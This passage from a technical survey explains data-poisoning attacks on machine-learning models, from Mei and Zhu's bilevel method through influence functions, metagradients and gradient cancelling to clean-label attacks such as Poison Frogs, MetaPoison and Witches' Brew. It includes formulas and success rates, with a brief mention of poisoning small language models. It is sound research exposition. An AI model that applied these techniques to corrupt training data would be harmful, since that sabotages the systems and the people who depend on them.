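Mei and Zhu came to the problem from machine teaching, which studies how to design a training set that leads a learner to a chosen model. In their version, the attacker starts from a clean dataset $D$ and chooses an altered dataset $D'$ to minimise

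$$R_A\big(\hat\theta(D')\big) + E_A(D', D)$$

The risk $R_A$ is small when the learned model suits the attacker, and the effort $E_A$ grows with the size of the changes to the training set. Setting $R_A$ to minus the validation loss gives an indiscriminate attack. An attacker who wants the model to learn particular parameters $\theta^*$ can instead set $R_A$ to the distance between the learned parameters $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$.

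Mei and Zhu's method covers learners that minimise a convex loss, possibly under constraints. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck. The method replaces the learner's minimisation with its Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the equations and inequalities that hold at a constrained optimum. This leaves a single optimisation problem. If the learner has no constraints, the conditions simply require the gradient to be zero.

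The implicit function theorem then gives the derivative. If the matrix of derivatives of the optimality equations with respect to the learner's variables has full rank, the optimum is locally a smooth function of the data, and its derivative has the same form as in the derivation above. For an unconstrained learner, that matrix is the Hessian. The attack repeatedly takes a gradient step on the data, corrects the result if it falls outside the permitted set, and retrains the learner. This requires quantities that can change continuously, so Mei and Zhu left attacks that flip class labels to future work.

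They demonstrated the method on a support vector machine that separated good wines from poor ones, using 1,600 wines with 11 measurements each. The attacker wanted the machine to rely almost entirely on alcohol content and could change any measurement of any wine. The optimised attack achieved this with an effort of 370, where effort is proportional to the sum of the squared changes. A simpler attack, which moved each wine just far enough to fit the desired model, took an effort of 515. In a second test, the attacker wanted a logistic-regression spam filter to ignore the word "credit". Deleting the word's frequency from all 4,601 emails took an effort of 390. The optimised attack lowered the word's frequency in spam and raised it in legitimate mail, which took an effort of 232.

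Their third example, which is small enough to follow by hand, fits a straight line to the number of days Lake Mendota, in Wisconsin, was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The line slopes downwards by about 0.1 days per year. The attacker wants to hide this warming trend by changing the recorded numbers until the line is flat.

If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack makes small changes across the whole record. It adds $0.1 \times (\text{year} - 1950)$ days to each year, which removes about 5 days from 1900, adds about 5 to 2000 and hardly alters the years around 1950. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack changes only the last year, which needs about 170 extra frozen days to flatten the line by itself. Both attacks produce the same flat line, but anyone who looked at the record would notice the second.

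### Influence functions

The Hessian becomes impractical to invert as models grow, because a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to compute the same gradients without forming the matrix. They used the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s to identify which observations a fitted model depends on.

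Suppose a learner minimises the average loss over $n$ examples, and one example $z$ receives a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The argument that gave the slope for a moving poison now gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

where $H$ is now the Hessian of the average loss. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, and adding a copy roughly to $\epsilon = +1/n$. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test input estimates how that loss would change, without any retraining. A similar formula covers small changes to a training input. Koh and Liang point out that attacking with it is mathematically equivalent to the earlier methods of Biggio and colleagues and of Mei and Zhu.

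To avoid inverting $H$, they solve the equation $Hs = \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$ for the vector $s$. Standard methods can do this using only products of $H$ with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. The same $s$ works for every training example, so an attacker can rank the whole dataset by influence and alter the most influential examples.

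The estimate is a straight-line extrapolation from the current model, so it can be inaccurate even for well-behaved learners. In the regression example, the influence of adding a poison to the ten clean points is $-x(x+1)/10$. At $x = 1$ the estimated change in $\theta$ is $-0.20$, close to the true $-0.18$. At $x = 3$ the estimate is $-1.2$, but the true change is only $-0.63$, because the poison nearly doubles the Hessian, from 10 to 19, and the estimate still uses 10. An attacker can therefore rely on influence functions for small steps but has to retrain to see what a strong poison does.

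Koh and Liang did retrain between steps. They attacked an Inception image network that distinguished dogs from fish, with all its layers frozen except the last. It was trained on 1,800 images and classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591, they searched for small changes to training images that would flip the prediction, without changing the labels. Altering one training image was enough for 57% of the test images, altering two for 77%, and altering ten for all but one. In a separate test, altering one training image that showed both a dog and a fish flipped the predictions on 16 of 30 photographs of a particular dog.

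The changes were extremely small, because Koh and Liang required each altered image to round to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original. This makes the attack less practical than it looks, because saving the altered image in an ordinary 8-bit format would turn it back into the original. The attacker would have to deliver pixel values at a higher precision. The experiment still shows how sensitive a model can be to its training data. The changes to the network's final features were large enough that a check on those features might have caught the altered images.

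### Why the estimates degrade in deep networks

Training only the last layer of Inception is a convex problem, equivalent to logistic regression on fixed features. The assumptions behind the gradient don't hold when all the layers are trained.

A deep network has many optima. Even the model $y = (a + b)x$ has infinitely many, because the data determine only the sum $a + b$. The Hessian $H$ of its loss has no inverse, because the loss is flat in the direction where $a$ rises as fast as $b$ falls. Networks have many such directions, and the random starting point determines where along them training ends. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $H$ so that an inverse exists. But this has the same effect as adding a penalty for moving away from the current parameters, which is absent from the actual training.

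Developers also usually stop training before the network reaches any optimum, so the gradient is not zero and the equation at the start of the derivation is false. The straight-line extrapolation adds further error, which is larger where the loss is sharply curved, and so does solving for $s$ only approximately.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured the combined effect by removing training examples, retraining and comparing the result with the estimates. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.95 in a network of 2,600 parameters and 0.24 in ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. In LeNet, a small older network, the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.28 when they switched from the highest-loss image to one with a typical loss. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. Retraining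 may partly explain these low values, because training for longer without removing any examples considerably changed the loss on one test image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated the sources of the mismatch. The different optima, the damping and the unfinished training accounted for most of it. The extrapolation and the approximate solver together contributed less than a tenth as much in most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate a different quantity rather than being fragile. That quantity is how the current network would change if it adjusted to the new data while staying close to its present predictions.

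That defence helps some attackers more than others. If the victim fine-tunes a public model whose parameters the attacker can download, influence functions estimate roughly what the attacker needs to know. If the victim trains from a new random start, the attacker has to predict the outcome of the kind of retraining that the estimates miss. Basu and colleagues found similar correlations whether they retrained from scratch or from the existing parameters, so the difference between the two cases may sometimes be small.

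*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes more exact gradients by differentiating through the whole training run. It predicts the effect of removing random training images with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. However, it holds the starting parameters and the order of the examples fixed, and an outside attacker rarely knows either. Other attacks on deep networks avoid the inverse Hessian by differentiating through only part of training or by matching gradients.

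Approximate influence functions can still produce poison that works. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested them on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each run altered 100 of 45,000 training images to push a network towards a chosen class on one test image, and the runs paired each of 200 test images with all ten classes. The network predicted the chosen class in 37% of runs, up from 10% before poisoning. The 10% is automatic, because each image's original prediction matches one of the ten choices. The probability of the chosen class rose in all 2,000 runs, but usually not by enough to change the prediction.

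The test also favoured the attacker, because the network trained normally for nine epochs (passes through the data) and the poison was added only for the tenth, so the attacker knew the parameters from which the poisoned training started. When Rosser and colleagues designed the poison on one type of network and used it on another, the effect was usually weaker, although occasionally it was almost as strong. The method was less effective on small language models, where the influence estimates were poorer and the attacker had to replace whole tokens instead of shifting pixel values slightly.

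## Lowering the overall accuracy of neural networks

One optimised digit raised the error of Biggio and colleagues' linear classifiers from 2–5% to 15–20%. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) tried a similar attack on a convolutional network, a type of neural network common in image recognition. They added 10 optimised images to 1,000 training images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. The network's error barely rose, whereas the same attack on logistic regression raised the error from 2% to 4.3%.

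### Why the early attacks failed on deep networks

A linear classifier applies the same weights to every input, so fitting a poisoned point changes its predictions on other inputs. A neural network can often fit the point with little effect on other inputs. In the regression example of the previous section, a poisoned point at $x = 3$ moved $\theta$ from 1 to 0.37. If the model had one extra parameter that affected only inputs near 3, it could fit that point exactly and keep $\theta = 1$. Large networks have a lot of this spare capacity. In Manoj and Blum's theory, spare capacity makes backdoors possible, but it makes indiscriminate attacks harder because they have to change the predictions on ordinary inputs.

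A deep network's loss is also non-convex, with many optima. The attacker therefore can't easily predict where training will end, and the implicit gradient described in the previous section becomes unreliable.

If spare capacity is the main obstacle, networks may really be robust, but if the difficulty lies in the optimisation, better attacks should succeed. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, looked for evidence by changing a network's parameters directly, without any poisoned data. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, a change half the size of the original parameters lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Their own earlier poisoning attack moved the parameters further, by 74% of their size, but lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. Parameters that give much lower accuracy therefore exist close to the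 good ones, but this experiment did not show whether poisoned data could lead training to them.

### Differentiating through the training run

Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided the assumption that training reaches an optimum. Their method, back-gradient optimisation, treats training as what the computer actually does, a sequence of $T$ small steps:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta_t, x_p)$$

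Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $J$ is the training loss including the poisoned point $x_p$. Each step is a differentiable function of the previous parameters and the poison, so the chain rule applies to the whole sequence. The calculation starts from the validation loss and works backwards. Let $a_t$ be the slope of the final validation loss with respect to the parameters at step $t$. Then

$$a_T = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T), \qquad a_t = (I - \eta H_t)\,a_{t+1}$$

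where $H_t$ is the Hessian of $J$ at $\theta_t$. The slope with respect to the poison adds up its effect at every step:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{val}}}{dx_p} = -\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_\theta J(\theta_t, x_p)\big)^{\top} a_{t+1}$$

This calculation does not require an inverse Hessian or a unique optimum. It uses the matrices only in products with a vector, as Koh and Liang's method does.

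In the regression example, an attacker who follows only the first few steps of training underestimates the poison's effect on a learner that trains to the end. With the poison at $x = 1$, the exact slope of $\theta$ was about $-0.24$. If training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a step size of 0.05, differentiating through three steps gives $-0.17$, five steps $-0.22$, and ten steps $-0.24$. Each figure is correct for a learner that stops at that step.

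Memory is the main constraint, because the backward pass uses the parameters from every training step. The convolutional network had over 450,000 parameters, or about 1.8 megabytes at four bytes each. Storing them for 10,000 steps would take about 18 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results. Muñoz-González and colleagues stored only the final parameters and recovered the earlier ones by running the updates in reverse. They also truncated training to 200 steps for a small neural network and 60 to 100 for linear models.

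Reversing a training step is inexact because it requires the gradient at the earlier parameters, which are not yet known. The published algorithm uses the gradient at the later parameters instead. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) classifies ordinary stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches) as non-reversible unless it uses momentum, and adds that reversal causes problems with numerical precision.

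The method worked on small models. With 100 training emails, poison amounting to 15% of the data raised the error of linear spam filters to as much as 30%, and that of a network with ten hidden neurons to 25%. The convolutional network was harder to poison. Poison designed for logistic regression had no effect on it, and poison designed for the network did no more harm to logistic regression than random label flips. However, the attack used only ten poisoned images, and Muñoz-González and colleagues called the experiment a proof of concept.

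### Choosing bad parameters first

Lu and colleagues approached the problem from the other end. They first chose parameters that make the network inaccurate, and then looked for data that would make training settle there. Their attack, gradient cancelling, has four steps:

1. Train a network on clean data, then change its parameters directly to lower its accuracy. Call the result $\theta^*$.
2. Compute the average gradient of the clean examples at $\theta^*$. This gradient would normally move training away from $\theta^*$.
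3. Start with copies of clean images and alter them until their gradient at $\theta^*$ cancels the clean one.
4. Add the altered images to the clean data and train a new network from scratch to measure the damage.

If the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ poisoned examples per clean example, and $g$ is the average gradient, the condition in step 3 is

$$g(D;\theta^*) + \varepsilon\, g(D_p;\theta^*) = 0$$

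The parameters $\theta^*$ stay fixed throughout the search, so the attacker doesn't have to retrain after each change to the poison, and the attack takes much less computation than a bilevel search. However, a zero gradient means only that training could stop at $\theta^*$. It doesn't guarantee that a network trained from a random initialisation will reach it.

Sometimes no poison can cancel the clean gradient. For logistic regression with two classes, Lu and colleagues derive the exact condition by taking the inner product of the equation with $\theta^*$. Let $m$ be a poisoned point's score under $\theta^*$, multiplied by its label of $+1$ or $-1$. The point contributes $-m/(1+e^m)$, which never falls below about $-0.278$. The point has to agree with $\theta^*$ to pull training towards it, but the more strongly it agrees, the smaller its gradient becomes. The attacker can therefore reach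 $\theta^*$ only if

$$\varepsilon \;\geq\; \tau = \frac{\langle \theta^*,\, g(D;\theta^*)\rangle}{0.278}$$

When the inner product is negative, the threshold is zero. It is also zero for least-squares regression, because a point's influence on the fitted line grows without limit as the point moves away from the line.

A classifier with one weight illustrates the condition. Suppose all the clean points lie at $x = 1$ with label $+1$ or at $x = -1$ with label $-1$. Any negative weight misclassifies them all.

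| Target weight | Poison needed per 100 clean points, any input allowed | Poison needed per 100 clean points, inputs between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 263 | 272 |
| −0.1 | 19 | 111 |

The two targets make exactly the same mistakes, but the less confident one is much easier to reach. Lu and colleagues found the same effect on MNIST. When they halved the target parameters of a logistic-regression classifier, the loss of accuracy rose from 23 to 44 percentage points with 3 poisoned images per 100 clean ones. The last column shows how much the attacker depends on extreme inputs. The 19 poisoned points that are enough to reach a weight of −0.1 lie almost 13 times as far out as any clean point.

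For neural networks and for classifiers with more than two classes, a similar condition is necessary but may not be sufficient. The proven threshold also falls as the number of classes grows. Lu and colleagues reported the two-class threshold because it predicted their results better, but it is about four times the proven minimum for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

In their experiments, gradient cancelling did far more damage than their earlier attack. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

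| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Changing the parameters directly | Gradient cancelling, 3 per 100 | Earlier attack, 3 per 100 | Two-class threshold, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 70.9 | 23.0 | 2.8 | 115 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 24.8 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 98 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 21.7 | 13.7 | 5.5 | 129 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 24.8 | 13.2 | 4.4 | 108 |

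All four experiments used far less poison than the threshold and still caused substantial damage. The threshold limits which parameters an attacker can reach, but a network can become much less accurate without reaching the parameters it rules out. With 129 poisoned images per 100 clean ones, the ResNet-18 lost 20.0 points of accuracy, close to the 21.7 points lost when the parameters were changed directly.

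Most of these poisoned images were invalid because Lu and colleagues let pixel values go outside the normal range. When they clipped the poisoned MNIST images to the range of the clean data, the accuracy lost by logistic regression at 3 poisoned images per 100 fell from about 23 points to 11, and the accuracy lost by the convolutional network fell from 9.6 points to 5.9.

### Metagradient descent

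Engstrom and colleagues returned to differentiating through training, but at a much larger scale. They use the term "metagradient" for the slope of a trained model's performance with respect to a choice made before training, in this case the pixels and labels of the poisoned images.

Their algorithm, REPLAY, solves the memory problem by recomputing intermediate states instead of storing or reversing them. It runs training once and saves only a few checkpoints. To go backwards, it restarts training from the last checkpoint, recovers the states after it, differentiates through them and deletes them. It then does the same from the checkpoint before that. If REPLAY divides a run of $T$ steps into $k$ segments, each segment into $k$ smaller ones, and so on, it stores roughly $k\log_k T$ states and does about $1 + \log_k T$ times the computation of the original run, plus the backward calculations.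 For 1,024 steps, $k = 2$ means storing about 20 states and doing as many training steps as 11 runs, while $k = 32$ means about 64 states and 3 runs. Every replay has to repeat the original run exactly, so REPLAY fixes the order of the examples and all other randomness.

Exact metagradients were of little use with ordinary training. Many were infinite, and others changed so abruptly that a small step in the indicated direction did not have the predicted effect. Engstrom and colleagues therefore looked for training procedures that respond smoothly to changes in the data. To test a procedure, they trained one network on the original images, one on images with a small random change, and one on images with twice that change. If the procedure is smooth, most parameters change in the same direction from the first network to the second as from the second to the third.

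Several changes to the network made training smoother:

- making its layers wider
- averaging neighbouring values instead of keeping only the largest
- rescaling the values inside the network before each non-linear step instead of after it
- dividing its final outputs by 10.

The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones.

The poisoning experiment used CIFAR-10, with 40,000 images for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The attacker could alter 1,000 training images, or 2.5%, as long as every pixel stayed within the valid range. The attack started from the unaltered images. At each step it computed the metagradient of the loss on a batch of validation images, moved every poisoned pixel a fixed amount in the direction that raised the loss, and corrected any values outside the valid range. The attack could also change labels and divide one label between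 several classes, which an ordinary dataset would not allow.

Engstrom and colleagues found that poisoned training data lowered test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean data. They measured this on newly trained networks with different random initialisations and data orders, so the effect did not depend on the particular training run for which the poison was computed.

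A real attacker cannot make the victim use a smooth training procedure. Engstrom and colleagues therefore also trained a standard version of the network on the poisoned data, and its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This loss of 10.2 points is the more realistic figure, although the standard network still closely resembled the one used to design the poison, and the attacker knew the rest of the training data.

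Engstrom and colleagues describe their result as an order of magnitude better than earlier attacks. Their attack lowered accuracy by 14 points, while gradient cancelling lowered it by less than 1 point in the same test. But Lu and colleagues had reported a drop of 13.7 points from gradient cancelling on CIFAR-10 with a similar share of poison. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their requirement that every poisoned image be valid. The improvement is therefore large if the poison must be images that can be saved in an ordinary file, but close to nothing if the attacker may submit arbitrary numbers. The first case matters more for a dataset collected from the web.

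This result weakens the case that deep networks are naturally robust, since a suitable search found poison that earlier methods had missed.

*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) uses poisoned samples to exploit degradation linked to ReLU units, which many networks use and which output zero whenever their input is negative. If training pushes a unit's input below zero for every example, its gradient is also zero, and it may stop learning. In tests on MNIST, some of the accuracy losses were still substantial after five epochs, but in other conditions the network recovered almost completely. The paper also lowers accuracy just by reordering clean examples, but an attacker who only contributes data usually cannot control their order. These short MNIST tests provide little evidence about larger networks or longer training.

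### When nearly all the data is altered

The attacks described so far alter a small share of the data. The task is very different for someone who controls all of it, such as a photographer who wants to publish pictures but prevent companies from training on them. Here the poisoner owns the data, and the victim is whoever trains on it without permission.

Huang, Ma and colleagues introduced a method for this in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021). They add a faint pattern $\delta_i$ to every image and keep the correct label. The pattern makes the training loss as small as possible:

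$$\min_\theta \;\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n} \;\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{with every pixel change at most } \epsilon$$

The patterns lower accuracy by giving the network a shortcut that makes the training images easier to classify. If all the cat pictures contain one kind of pattern and all the dog pictures another, the network can learn the labels from the patterns instead of from what cats and dogs look like. Clean test images don't have the patterns, so the network does badly on them.

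Logistic loss shows why learning stops. For an example with score $m$ in favour of its correct label, the gradient of the loss with respect to $m$ has magnitude $1/(1+e^m)$. This is 0.5 at the start, when $m = 0$, but only about 0.007 once the shortcut has raised $m$ to 5. The network learns this easy pattern first, and the examples then produce almost no gradient for learning anything else.

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues altered each training image so that an already trained network mistook it for another class, but kept the original label. For example, a picture labelled "cat" may gain faint features that the network associates with dogs. A new network trained on these images learns to associate those features with cats, so it tends to classify clean pictures of dogs, which contain the same features, as cats. Its accuracy can therefore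 fall below that of random guessing.

Both methods require altering almost all of the training data. If 80% of 50,000 images contain the shortcut, the other 10,000 still have a high loss after the network has learned it, and the network can reduce that loss only by learning real features. It may then do about as well as a network trained on those 10,000 images alone. Lu and colleagues treat unlearnable examples as the extreme case of their theory, where there is no clean gradient left to cancel, and point out that results from this case don't show the effect of the poisoning rate. So a large fall in accuracy from unlearnable examples doesn't show what someone who contributes 1% of a dataset could do.

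Owners may also want to let some people train on the data. In *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025) imagine a company that publishes unlearnable dash-cam images and gives approved researchers a secret key. The researchers use the key to confirm that the images are poisoned, then run the company's software to remove the patterns. The check multiplies each pixel value by a number from the key and adds up the results. A watermark that changes $q$ pixel values by $\epsilon_w$ each can raise this sum by $q\epsilon_w$, while the sum for an image with $d$ values varies by chance by an amount of the order of $\sqrt{d}$. The watermark therefore has to change about $\sqrt{d}/\epsilon_w$ values if it is added to images that are already poisoned.

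People without the key can often recover much of the lost accuracy. One way is adversarial training, which slightly alters the training images at every step to make them as hard as possible for the current network to classify. The network can then no longer rely on patterns that a small change can erase or reverse, so it has to learn sturdier features. This takes much more computation than ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat. Simpler processing can also help, such as converting images to greyscale when the pattern lies in the colours, or compressing them heavily enough to destroy fine detail.

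Researchers have designed patterns that survive some of these countermeasures, but the owner has to choose a pattern before publishing the data, and anyone who keeps a copy of the data can wait for a countermeasure that removes the pattern.

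## Attacks that leave every label correct

If an attacker puts stickers on photographs of stop signs and relabels them "speed limit", anyone who compares the photographs with their labels can see the mismatch. The attack fails if the company training the model labels the photographs itself, because an annotator will label a stop sign "stop" even if it has a sticker on it.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies only images and the victim's own annotators label them correctly, so checking the labels against the images does not reveal the attack.

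Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label one particular photograph of a fish as a dog. If they controlled the labels, they could add that photograph to the training set as a "dog", and a large network would probably memorise it. When annotators assign the labels, the attacker needs images that look like dogs to them but affect training much as the mislabelled fish would.

### Feature collision

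Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start from a target image $t$, here the fish, and a base image $b$ from the class that the attacker wants the model to predict, here a dog. Let $f(x)$ be the features of image $x$ that feed into the network's final layer. The poison is

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

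The first term pulls the poison's features towards the fish's, the second keeps the poison's pixels close to the dog's, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The search alternates between a gradient step that reduces the first term and a small move back towards $b$. Both terms can be small at once because many tiny pixel changes, each chosen to push the features the same way, add up to a large change in $f(x)$.

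The attack works best when the victim freezes the feature extractor and trains only the final layer, which is a linear classifier. Let its score for "dog" be $w \cdot f(x) + c$, and suppose that training gives the poison a positive score $m$, as its label requires. The score of the fish is then at least

$$m - \|w\|\,\|f(p) - f(t)\|$$

The fish's score is positive, and the classifier calls it a dog, whenever the distance between its features and the poison's is less than $m/\|w\|$, the poison's own distance from the decision boundary. The boundary has to move to put the poison on the dog side, and the fish is close enough to end up there too.

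Shafahi and colleagues tested this on Koh and Liang's dog-and-fish task, in which the victim trains only the final layer. They attacked each of 1,099 test images separately, adding one poisoned image each time. Their success rate was 100%, compared with 57% when Koh and Liang altered one training image. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The success rate was still 100% when no pixel could change by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

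The task was unusually favourable to the attacker. The final layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues caution that a perfect success rate is not generally possible when a victim retrains only the final layer.

### What changes when the features can move

Shafahi and colleagues also attacked a small CIFAR-10 network that had been trained on clean data and was then trained further on the poisoned set, with all its layers adjustable. A single poisoned frog image could no longer make the network classify an airplane as a frog. The earlier layers changed until the poison's features lay among those of other frogs, while the airplane's features stayed where they were and the final decision boundary barely moved. The attack failed because the poison depends on a flaw in the feature extractor,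 and training on the poison with its correct label repairs that flaw.

To make the poison and the target harder to separate, the researchers made 50 poisoned images from different base images, blending a copy of the target into each base at 30% opacity. This made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of attempts. With airplanes as targets and frogs as bases, the attack succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of those the network had classified with the least confidence. The attack failed if the blending, the varied base images or the optimisation was left out.

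Feature collision is even harder when the victim trains from scratch, because the victim's features don't exist yet and the attacker has to design the collision in a surrogate's features. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) tried feature collision against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, and it failed at every poison budget they tried.

### Surrounding the target

Even when the victim freezes the features, the attacker may not know which network produced them. A poison that collides with the target in one network's feature space may lie some distance from it in another's. The Convex Polytope attack, which Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, only requires that several poisons surround the target, rather than collide with it.

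The requirement comes from a fact about linear classifiers. Suppose the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features,

$$f(t) = \sum_j c_j f(p_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j c_j = 1$$

A linear classifier's score for the target is then the same weighted average of its scores for the poisons. If all the poisons score above zero, so does the target. Zhu and colleagues also prove that if the target lies outside the region the poisons enclose, some linear classifier gives the attacker's chosen label to every poison but not to the target.

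Suppose a target is at $(0, 0)$ in a two-dimensional feature space. A single poison at $(0.2, 0)$ is very close to it, but the vertical line $x = 0.1$ separates the two. Poisons at $(-3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ are each more than 3 units away, yet no straight line can put both on one side and the target on the other.

With $m$ surrogate networks, whose features are $f_1, \dots, f_m$, the attacker minimises

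$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|f_i(t) - \sum_j c_{ij} f_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_i(t)\|^2}$$

while keeping every pixel change below a fixed limit. The weights $c_{ij}$ can differ between surrogates, so the target may sit in a different part of the enclosed region in each one. The looser requirement also makes the poison less visible. When Zhu and colleagues made ordinary feature collisions against several networks at once, the outline of the target fish began to show in the poisoned images. They report that Convex Polytope succeeded more than half the time against unknown networks with 1% of the training set poisoned.

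The search can stop when the target is only just inside the enclosed region, so the target may fall outside it in an unfamiliar network. Bullseye Polytope, which Aghakhani and colleagues proposed in 2020, fixes all the weights at $1/k$ for $k$ poisons. This places the target at the centre of the poisons, with some room to move in every direction, and the attacker no longer has to search for the weights.

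### Looking a few training steps ahead

Huang and colleagues returned to the bilevel problem to attack networks trained from scratch. Their method, MetaPoison, differentiates through training like back-gradient optimisation, but it follows only two steps at a time:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta_1)$$

$J$ is the training loss with the poison included. The attacker takes the loss for the wrong label on the target at $\theta_2$, computes how it depends on the poisoned pixels, and changes the pixels to lower that loss. Two steps are enough to give a useful direction. In the regression example, following too few steps underestimated the slope but gave the right sign.

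A poison designed with one surrogate worked only for that surrogate's parameters at that point in training. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged over 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training. After every change to the poison, they trained each surrogate for one more epoch on clean data, restarting it from new random parameters once its training was complete. As a result, the poison had to work at different stages of training and from different starting parameters.

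The attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes, with 500 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The poisoning changed pixel values by at most 8 and shifted the colours slightly. Each success rate came from ten target images, with six newly trained networks per target. Huang and colleagues also uploaded the poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its architecture and training settings. More than 15% of attacks succeeded there with 250 poisoned images.

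MetaPoison can also carry out attacks that feature collision cannot. In one test, the poisons came from the target's own class and made the network assign the target to a different class. Someone could use this kind of attack to evade a face-recognition system by submitting altered photographs of themselves for its training set. With 10% of the training set poisoned, the network misclassified the target bird in every run and the target airplane in 95% of runs.

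### Gradient matching

MetaPoison's averaging takes a lot of computation. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated that one MetaPoison attack takes as much as almost 9,000 epochs of ordinary training. Their own attack needs only one trained surrogate, whose parameters $\theta$ stay fixed throughout.

They begin with the attack that correct labels rule out. If the fish were in the training set with the label "dog", it would contribute the gradient

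$$g_t = \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(t), \text{dog})$$

where $f_\theta$ now stands for the whole network. The attacker instead takes real dog images $x_i$, adds small changes $\delta_i$, and tries to make their combined gradient

$$g_P = \sum_i \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i), \text{dog})$$

point in the same direction. The quantity to minimise is

$$1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\, g_P\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_P\|}$$

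which is 0 when the directions agree exactly and 1 when they are perpendicular. The formula ignores the sizes of the gradients because these vary greatly over the course of training, and no fixed set of images could match them all.

Agreement in direction is enough because of how gradient descent works. Suppose the victim takes a step of size $\eta$ against its training gradient $g$. The attacker's loss, which measures how far the network is from calling the fish a dog, then changes by approximately

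$$-\eta\,\langle g_t,\, g\rangle$$

If the angle between the two gradients is below 90 degrees and the training step is small enough, the step lowers the attacker's loss, even though the victim never trains on the fish. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the alignment stays above some fixed positive value and the steps are suitably small, training approaches a point where the gradient of the attacker's loss is zero. The network does not necessarily classify the fish as a dog at that point.

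The proof also assumes more than the attack guarantees. The attacker aligns the gradients at one set of parameters, but the victim's network passes through many others during training. The gradient $g$ also includes the clean data. If 1% of the training set is poisoned, the average poisoned gradient has to point towards the attacker's goal 99 times as strongly as the average clean gradient points away from it. Geiping and colleagues therefore measured the alignment while a network trained. On poisoned data, the alignment stayed positive on average throughout, but on clean data it turned negative after the first phase.

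Data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of training images that most developers use, can undo the attacker's pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker applied random crops and flips while designing the poison, the rate rose to 91%.

Geiping and colleagues compared four attacks on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, with 1% of the images poisoned. Each result covers ten targets, with eight networks trained per target.

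| Attack | Six-layer network, pixel changes up to 32 | ResNet-18, pixel changes up to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 79% | 4% |
| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |
| MetaPoison | 35% (changes up to 16) | 43% |

The feature-based attacks did reasonably well against the shallow network when they could make large pixel changes, so training from scratch does not always defeat them. They failed almost completely against the deeper network.

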